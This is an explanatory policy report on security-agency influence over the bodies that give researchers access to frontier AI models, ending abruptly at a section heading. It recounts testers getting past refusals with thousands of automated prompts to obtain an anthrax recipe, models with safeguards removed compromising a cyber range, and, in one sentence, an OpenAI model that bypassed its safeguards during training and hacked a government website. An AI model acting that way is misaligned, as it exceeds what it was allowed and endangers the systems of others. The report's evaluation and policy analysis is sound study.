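# Security-agency influence over institutions that broker access to frontier AI models

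## How researchers reach frontier models through a broker, and where security agencies come in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and decide who may study them closely and how early. An access broker is an organization that obtains access from these companies and decides which researchers may use it, for what purposes and on what terms.

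The best-known brokers are public bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

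Both brokers belong to civilian departments and already work with security agencies, meaning a state's defence, intelligence, nuclear-weapons and national cyber-security bodies. People disagree about whether those agencies should go further and house the brokers, staff them, set their tasks or overrule them. Some want the brokers inside security agencies. Others want a civilian broker that publishes its findings, and a third group wants a civilian broker with a separate classified track for dangerous work.

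### Why a public account is not enough

Anyone can query a released model through a website or a paid programming interface, but this tests the model and its filters together. If the public version declines to explain how to culture anthrax, a researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are hiding it. The evaluation may therefore miss a dangerous capability that the model has, an error that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call a false negative in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that query limits can keep results from reaching statistical significance, and that public access begins only at release, too late for any finding to affect the decision to release the model.

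The query limit matters because a researcher may need many queries to find a rare failure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average. A researcher with 1,000 queries will miss it about nine times in ten, and one with 10,000 queries will still miss it more than a third of the time.

The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four AISI testers asked a chatbot for an anthrax recipe and were refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced the recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. An ordinary account would probably hit its usage limits or be banned well before then.

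### The levels of access

The next level of access above public use lets researchers query a model in the same way, but with higher limits and before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. That is enough time for a team to run its existing tests, but seldom enough to build new ones or repeat those that broke.

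Researchers may also get models with reduced safeguards. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse requests, or may switch off the separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its latest cyber test, which used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted way in. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

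Customers can't necessarily get the performance those figures describe. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public model has tighter cyber safeguards, and that anyone who wants fuller cyber access must pass extra vetting. AISI also cautioned that no human defenders watched the network and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Still, nobody could have run this test through the public interface, because the public version refuses the task.

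A researcher may also see the reasoning traces, the text a model generates on the way to its answer. These help distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. Charnock and colleagues classify access to both reasoning traces and reduced-safeguard versions as "black-box", since the researcher still sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The term therefore covers anything from an early look at the public product to a model with its refusals removed, and readers can tell little from the label alone about how good an evaluation could have been.

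Researchers can learn more about a model with access to its internals than by prompting alone. They can use log-probabilities (the scores a model assigns to each possible next word) to estimate how likely an answer is without sampling thousands of times and counting. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on their own data, can bring out abilities that prompting leaves hidden, which gives a firmer upper bound on what the model could do. Researchers can also use activations (the model's internal numerical states) and gradients (the signals used to adjust the model during training) in attacks that sometimes find dangerous behaviour that was missed in prompting.

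The last level is access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model anywhere and train out its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) proposes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats this as a separate level, just short of full access. The 2024 paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers additional information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

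Few outsiders get the kinds of access further down this list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box querying and dependent on the developer's discretion.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because each deeper level of access raises both the value of what a researcher can learn and the damage a leak could do. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can likely contain these risks. However, much of their evidence comes from audit practice in other industries, and they concede that the cryptographic tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale work. Until they are, deep access requires vetted people and secure rooms. Security agencies already have many of both,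 which is a large part of their case for having a role.

### Brokers that test and brokers that pass access on

Some brokers obtain a model and test it with their own staff. Others give access to researchers elsewhere. They can include model credits in a grant or pay an outside team to run a particular test. They can also bring an academic onto their staff temporarily on secondment, or let a visitor work on a model in a secure room from which nothing can be removed.

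If the broker does its own testing, outside researchers depend on what it publishes, so secrecy hurts them most. If it instead gives them access to the models, their main concern is how it screens people, because they depend on it to let them in.

Most government institutes mainly test models. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and pre-deployment access to leading models. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It was then signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought the total to five laboratories, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Evaluators from across the US government may join CAISI's tests, but its announcement does not mention a similar role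 for academics.

Outside researchers mostly get results, tools and money from AISI, rather than access to models. AISI publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 per project for work on systemic safety, and the following month it offered a bounty for new evaluations. In March 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, opened another funding round to researchers and non-profits worldwide and promised to prioritise ideas that would not otherwise be pursued (DSIT, 2025). The total now exceeds £15 million. AISI lists pre-deployment access among its own resources and grants among the things it does for others. It also mentions "countless collaborations" with outside teams but doesn't state how much access to the models those teams get.

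The United States offers researchers less. NIST runs a consortium of about 280 organisations, which it reopened to new members in May 2026 under a name that no longer includes "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has shared no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also partnered with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential. If that work succeeds, it could make deeper outside access easier to grant.

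The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a purer version of the second kind, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers so that no company picks its own auditor.

### Routes of influence

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI relies on the goodwill of the laboratories. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the American framework for testing models' hacking ability, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary. This makes a broker easy to pressure, since anyone with influence over the developers can also influence the broker's access to models. There are five main routes for this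 influence.

A government can place the broker inside a security agency or under its formal direction. Britain already does this with cyber-security advice: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public, is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Neither AI institute has been placed in this position. The closest case is a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. It is perhaps only a partial example, because one of the two bosses is a scientific adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to The Information, which cited a White House official.

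Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. He no longer runs it; de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors.

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million as part of a package it justified by the need for resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. No security agency provides this money, but an institute funded on those grounds will produce cyber and biological results to justify it.

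In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

**Control of who may take part.** In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but AISI had said that no organisation outside the US had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A government can also restrict individuals' access by nationality or clearance.

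Four of these five routes leave the broker in the same parent department, so the parent department is a poor guide to who is in charge. AISI has only ever been part of civilian departments. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when a new prime minister abolished its old department (Raconteur, *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, but the White House removed its chosen head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Politicians with no security agency behind them can therefore also steer a broker, meaning influence it without formal control, so it would be a mistake to attribute every intervention to security agencies.

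Not all contact with security agencies is steering. As far as an outsider can judge, the NCSC was simply offering its expertise when it helped to review the security design of Zero Energy. AISI then published the results with a long list of caveats.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classification is a government's formal restriction on access to information. The usual grades run up to "top secret", according to how much harm disclosure would do. A security clearance is an official finding, after vetting, that a person may see information up to a certain grade. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see only what their current work requires.

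A researcher has to meet all of these requirements at once. For example, if a university chemist wants to know how well a new model helps with nerve agents, and a government laboratory has tested this on a classified system, she cannot read the result without a clearance. Even with one, she may be told she has no need to know it. She also cannot repeat the test or tell her students that it went wrong. A non-disclosure agreement with a company is milder because it is a contract whose terms the two sides can negotiate, whereas leaking classified material can be a crime. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, so tests of the same model can now produce both public findings and findings that almost nobody may read.

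### "Safety" and "security"

"Safety" and "security" overlap in meaning, and people on different sides of this debate use them differently. "Safety" usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend, without causing accidents or pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Some people also include bias and harm to users. "Security" usually means protection against an adversary, such as a criminal who uses the model to hack a hospital, a terrorist who wants a pathogen, or a foreign service that steals the weights. Officials may also use it to mean national security, which includes how a country's models compare with its rivals'.

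Safety and security are hard to separate. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health-statistics website. A safety failure caused this security breach, since the model did something its developer had not wanted.

What a broker works on, and which of its results outsiders can read, are better evidence of security-agency influence than its name. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the change as a broadening of its mandate, and the institute still lists alignment (whether a system behaves as intended) among its research areas.

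### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **February and June 2025:** The British and then the American institute drop "Safety" from their names.
- **July 2026:** AISI moves to the Cabinet Office.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability.
- **September and October 2026:** AISI loses and regains early access to new American models.
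- **December 2026:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

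## The case for placing access under security agencies

Security housing means placing an access broker inside a security agency or under its formal direction. Five arguments support it. Ministers and officials in London and Washington have publicly made parts of these arguments, mostly to justify working more closely with security agencies rather than to move a broker into one. A civilian broker can also employ people with security clearances and build a secure room, so an argument that calls only for those two things does not support security housing.

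### The gravest risks are security matters

The worst possible uses of a frontier model include shutting down a power grid, releasing a pathogen and building a nuclear weapon. Governments already make security agencies responsible for preventing such attacks. Proponents argue that a model that makes an attack easier changes the threat those agencies have to manage, so they should also control who gets the model and who tests it.

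Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, relied on the first half of this argument when he renamed AISI in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also said the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He told AISI to test both open and closed models, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, as saying that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security".

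American officials gave similar reasons in 2026. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

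Researchers could test whether the gravest risks come from adversaries by counting how many serious incidents began with a person misusing a model and how many with a model doing something its developer did not want. Kyle himself warned, citing the International AI Safety Report, that risks may also come "from the models themselves". Preventing a repeat of the OpenAI model's hack of an Australian government website, for example, depends on understanding how developers train models, and intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage in that.

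Even if adversaries caused every serious incident, that would not mean a security agency should run the tests. Governments treat hijacking as a security matter but leave aircraft certification to civilian regulators. Kyle kept AISI in his own department, where it could use the help of security and defence bodies without taking orders from them. He described its work with the Home Office, the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

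### Only cleared staff know what attackers can already do

A model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to what an attacker could do without it. To estimate this, an evaluator needs to know what attackers can already do, and some of that information is secret. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to make a weapon, where earlier programmes failed and which software flaws a foreign service already exploits.

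Suppose a model gives correct advice on keeping a toxin stable in storage. A university chemist might call this harmless because the information is in textbooks. An analyst who has read classified reports might call it dangerous, knowing that the last group to try failed at this step and never found the published information.

A government could test how often specialists need classified facts to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. It could give the same transcripts to specialists with and without clearances, ask each group which answers would really help, and check whether classified facts explained the disagreements. It could then publish the rate of agreement without revealing those facts. Clearances probably matter more for nuclear weapons, where states have kept much of the design knowledge secret for decades, than for hacking, where companies and independent researchers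 find many of the security flaws.

A civilian broker can meet much of this need by hiring or borrowing cleared staff. Gold reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI offers "technical, scientific and national security expertise" beyond the company's own testing. CAISI was then part of a standards laboratory. Transformer notes that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found. This is good evidence that civilian institutes can attract technical talent, although finding a flaw in a model's safeguards is a different skill from judging what a terrorist group lacks.

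The need-to-know rule gives some advantage to placing access under a security agency. An agency may share its conclusions with another department but withhold the sources behind them, so a tester at a civilian institute, even one with a clearance, may have to request each piece of intelligence and may not know what to request. A tester inside the agency would probably get it more easily. How much this matters depends on how often agencies refuse such requests, which an auditor with access to the records could count.

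### Developers will share sensitive models only with bodies that can protect them

Before handing over weights or a reduced-safeguard model, a developer will want to know who can enter the building, whether the computers connect to the internet and whether the staff have passed vetting. Security agencies have spent decades protecting secrets from foreign spies. If developers trust only them with the most sensitive versions, a civilian broker and every researcher who depends on it will get a weaker model to test.

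Civilian bodies have already been given access to models with reduced safeguards, so this access has not required a security agency. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with safeguards off, and The Decoder reports that AI companies also give CAISI versions with reduced guardrails. AISI and CAISI were both civilian bodies at the time.

Weights are a harder case. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, this could mean using a service the developer hosts or running a model in an environment the government controls. The second arrangement would normally put a copy of the weights on government machines. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

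Security agencies are not guaranteed access either. Two months earlier, parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 amid a supply-chain dispute involving the company, according to DiMolfetta (2026).

Developers may have reasons to prefer a civilian tester. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that national-security officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release. OpenAI has talked with the administration about the importance of preserving CAISI's power. The NSA also wants the models for its own work, so it is a customer as well as an examiner for any company that submits one for testing. That could make the company more generous, if it hopes for a contract, or more careful about what it reveals.

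The clearest test of whether security agencies get more access would compare what one developer gave a civilian institute and a security agency for the same model, including which safeguards it removed, how long access lasted and whether it handed over weights. If the agency consistently got more, researchers would need to find out whether the reason was its legal status or its more secure building. If it was the building, a civilian broker could overcome the disadvantage by building its own secure room or sending cleared staff to work in the agency's.

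### Publication can help attackers

A report evaluating an AI model can help attackers. If it describes the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, readers can copy them. If it shows that the model can break into a certain kind of network and its rivals cannot, criminals learn which model to pay for or steal. Defenders learn the same things, but a hospital may need months to replace vulnerable equipment, while an attacker can start the same day. Supporters of placing access under security agencies conclude that a body used to handling secrets should decide what is published.

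US officials gave a different, administrative reason for halting CAISI's reports in June 2026. According to people who spoke to the Journal, Cairncross and others wanted publication to stop while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had just signed. The halt would also cover reports that tell an attacker very little, such as a new edition of CAISI's earlier comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones.

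Investigators could check the argument by looking for methods from published evaluations in later attacks and estimating how soon attackers would have discovered them anyway. A panel of security specialists could also mark the passages in a draft that would save an attacker time. If they marked only prompts and technical details, the broker could remove those and publish the rest. If they also marked the main result, the case for secrecy would be much stronger, because editing could not make the report safe.

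Civilian bodies can keep secrets too. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, would let CAISI's director choose whether to publish an evaluation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would exempt information from companies from freedom-of-information requests and require a company's consent before the centre made it public. It would also let the centre run classified evaluations while staying inside NIST. The committee evidently sees no need to move the centre to keep dangerous findings from attackers.

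### A security mission survives changes of government

Political parties disagree about regulating technology companies, but nearly all want protection from foreign attack. A broker with a security mission might therefore keep its staff and budget when power changes hands, while a new government could dismiss a "safety" institute as its predecessor's project. Outside researchers would benefit from this stability because a three-year study needs access throughout.

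Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the AI Security and Innovation Act, has said it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that Congress should make CAISI permanent but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes that policy based on executive orders and agency guidance can shift with each election. These are reasons to pass a law, but they don't support placing access under a security agency.

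CAISI's history also counts against the argument. The institute survived the change from President Biden to President Trump with "Safety" still in its name. It was least stable later, when national security was already central to its work. After the White House removed Collin Burns, Fall took over and resigned within about three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

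A supporter could reply that CAISI had a security mission without the protection of a security agency. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the budgets and staff turnover of civilian and security science bodies through several changes of government, allowing for whether each body had a basis in law. Clearances and secure rooms do not affect the result. Even the AI Security and Innovation Act offers limited protection, since the section establishing the centre would expire after five years.

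### Proposals to move the American centre

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to transfer the centre to another agency within the department or make it an agency of its own. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also write the NIST centre into law and require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports.

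Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the centre would license the private organisations that audit AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office places the centre "within the Department of Commerce" without mentioning NIST, and Transformer reads the draft as moving the centre out of NIST. The summary gives no reason for the location, but one may be that licensing auditors is close to regulation, which NIST, as a standards laboratory, does not normally do.

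Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, according to two people who described the House committee's discussions to Transformer. The lawmakers' general reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with the centre's work on safety. The table gives the more specific reasons for each destination and includes the White House plan from October.

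| Destination | Reason offered | Would this be security housing? |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in Commerce | None in either House text; Obernolte's bill leaves the pros and cons to a study | No |
| Department of Energy | It has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies | Only if the centre joined the part that runs the nuclear-weapons programme |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | It has expertise in military use | Yes |
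| State Department | It has expertise in international diplomacy | No |
| White House, for three senior officials | Coordination with Commerce had been poor | Partly, through the National Cyber Director |

The worry about Commerce is reasonable, but the War Department also has a conflict of interest. A June 2026 directive requires defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their personnel quickly, so an evaluator there could face pressure to approve a model that its department was waiting to use. The Energy Department's existing agreement with AI companies could create a similar problem. Transformer did not expect the centre to leave NIST soon.

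The White House has moved faster than Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October plan became public, according to the report CNA carried. By 8 November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Supporters say the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear politicians could alter or mute its findings.

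Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and asked him to coordinate federal work on AI. That role could give Clayton considerable influence over the centre, even if the centre stays in the Commerce Department.

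## The case for a civilian broker that publishes

The main alternative to placing a broker inside a security agency is a civilian broker that studies a wide range of harms, admits researchers without clearances and publishes what it finds. Two research groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, made parts of this case in February 2025, when AISI dropped "Safety" from its name. Neither thinks a civilian parent department is enough, and both have criticised AISI.

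### Harms that are not security threats

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients for treatment, and the model wrongly ranks patients from some ethnic groups too low. Nobody has attacked the hospital, so a security agency has no particular reason to investigate. A broker that takes its tasks from such an agency will probably spend its limited time with each model on something else.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made this objection to the renaming. He accepted that national security is "an essential duty of any government" and called fast action on criminal misuse laudable. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope, and he could not tell whether anyone else would take it on. Say reports that he also wanted work on AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the International AI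 Safety Report's finding that harms from bias and discrimination are already well established. Peter Kyle had used the same report to support his own position.

The government replied that other bodies cover those harms. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, and that data-protection and equality law already apply (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The trade association techUK (2025) still listed societal impact among AISI's research subjects three months after the renaming.

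This reply works fairly well for the hospital, because a regulator can examine the ranking tool and the patients' records. It works less well when hundreds of products share one biased model, because an equality regulator without early access to that model has to find the same fault in one product after another.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of AISI also predates the new name. In May 2024, its *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for testing systems in the settings where people use them, and for legal powers in place of voluntary cooperation. By July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

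### Safety thresholds and national security

AI Now was more worried about AI in defence. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate risks such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would get these systems approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

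Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out the reasoning at length in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished how much risk a society will tolerate from the threshold at which someone must act to reduce it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and let others decide what is acceptable.

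Once a society chooses a threshold, engineers must show that a particular system meets it. One common scale grades safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The strictest grade allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the system is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI-safety organisations have skipped the public decision. They say these groups cite an arms race with China and speculative catastrophes to justify rapid adoption, and replace analysis of specific hazards with general tests of what a model can do. The paper calls this "safety revisionism". It argues that armed forces consequently adopt unreliable models that give adversaries new ways to attack them, so lowering standards for the sake of national security damages it. They add that corporate secrecy about the models and military classification of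 their use make the problem worse.

The paper only partly supports the case for a civilian broker. Some of the standards it proposes restoring are military, and it mainly criticises AI companies. It also criticises AISI, then part of a civilian department, for relying on capability tests. A defence agency that strictly applied its own engineering rules might meet the paper's standards better than a civilian institute that did not.

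Capability tests estimate how much a model could help an attacker, while a failure rate describes how reliably a system does a defined job. A general-purpose model has no single job, so nobody can simply set a permitted failure rate for it. The paper also treated many claims about capabilities as speculative, but that view is harder to maintain about hacking since AISI's Zero Energy results. Its question about who sets the threshold still stands, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to answer it in any AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

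### Findings that others can check

When a broker publishes its methods and results, other researchers can repeat the test, find mistakes and build on the work, which they cannot do if it publishes only a verdict.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department had apparently heard from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said she had seen Amazon's findings and that the prompts in them were designed for defensive work. Researchers who had not seen the findings could not check whether she was right.

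The White House's framework for testing models has the same problem on a larger scale, because only the participating companies get the details. Aya Ibrahim of AI Now told The Morning Dispatch that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Semafor points out that governments do not use secret tests to approve medicines or cars, and that secrecy gives people less reason to trust the result. The same column suggests that the government has little to hide yet because the testing is so immature. This immaturity makes a cover-up less likely but outside criticism more useful, since new methods tend to contain mistakes.

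A finding can be useful even if it isn't published. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government testers have told OpenAI and Anthropic about flaws in their models. The companies can repair these flaws before attackers read about them. But when a finding stays private, other researchers may spend months rediscovering the problem or never learn that their own model has it.

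### Qualified people whom vetting excludes

Security clearances usually go to citizens, and the checks can take months. A broker that requires clearances will lose many foreign students and academics, along with people who don't want the government to examine their private lives or restrict what they publish. Some of these people will be the best qualified for a particular test.

A civilian parent does not prevent this, since the June order against foreign nationals came from CAISSI's own parent department. A civilian broker also has to check people before giving them a model with its refusals removed. But it can match the checks to the project, so that someone measuring bias through a normal interface faces fewer checks than someone testing a model's advice on pathogens.

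### The conflict of interest

Security agencies guard against AI models and also use them. In the spring of 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report relayed by Resilient Cyber.

Suppose testers at such an agency discover a kind of prompt that makes a popular model ignore its instructions. A safety researcher would want the developer to know quickly and other researchers to study the fault. The agency has the same reasons to disclose it, but also has reasons to wait. If its own analysts need the model, a damaging report could delay their access. If a foreign ministry uses the model, the fault may offer a way into the ministry's systems until the developer fixes it.

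Officials must then weigh a benefit to their own work against a possible harm to strangers. They can do this honestly and still decide differently from the safety researcher. If the finding is classified, outsiders can't see how they decided, or even that there was a decision to make. Cryptographers have long had a similar worry about the NSA, which both protects codes and breaks them.

The best reply is that these agencies also have to defend their own country's computers. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) says that the NSA's own hackers considered some software flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the manufacturer.

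Civilian departments have conflicts of interest too. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that the British government announced AISI's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. A ministry that wants a company's help has a reason to go easy on it. Independence from industry, which Khlaaf demands, therefore matters as much as independence from security agencies.

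### How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

American agencies have faced this choice for years with "zero-days", software flaws that the manufacturer does not know about and so has not fixed. An agency can report a zero-day, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for breaking into other people's computers. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for choosing, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

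1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies.
2. Those agencies have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their offensive or defensive work.
3. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, as well as the State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments.
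4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If not, the board reviews the decision every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. However, flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or gets from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, are exempt from review. Nobody from outside government sits on the board. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest.

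Outsiders cannot tell from the public figures how well the process works. In fiscal year 2023 agencies disclosed 39 flaws, of which ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The appendix omits the number they kept, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. At that rate the board would have kept four or fewer in 2023, but outsiders cannot check this, and the figure excludes every flaw that did not go through the review.

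Healey and his students estimated that the government's stockpile held between two dozen and 225 vulnerabilities, fewer than the thousands many had suspected, according to The Intercept (2017). But a single flaw can do enormous damage if it leaks. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) gives the examples of WannaCry and NotPetya, malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 using an exploit leaked from the NSA.

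Supporters of housing the broker in a security agency can fairly say that agencies with an interest in secrecy appear to disclose most of the flaws they review. Critics can answer that the public has to take this on trust. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that outsiders don't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

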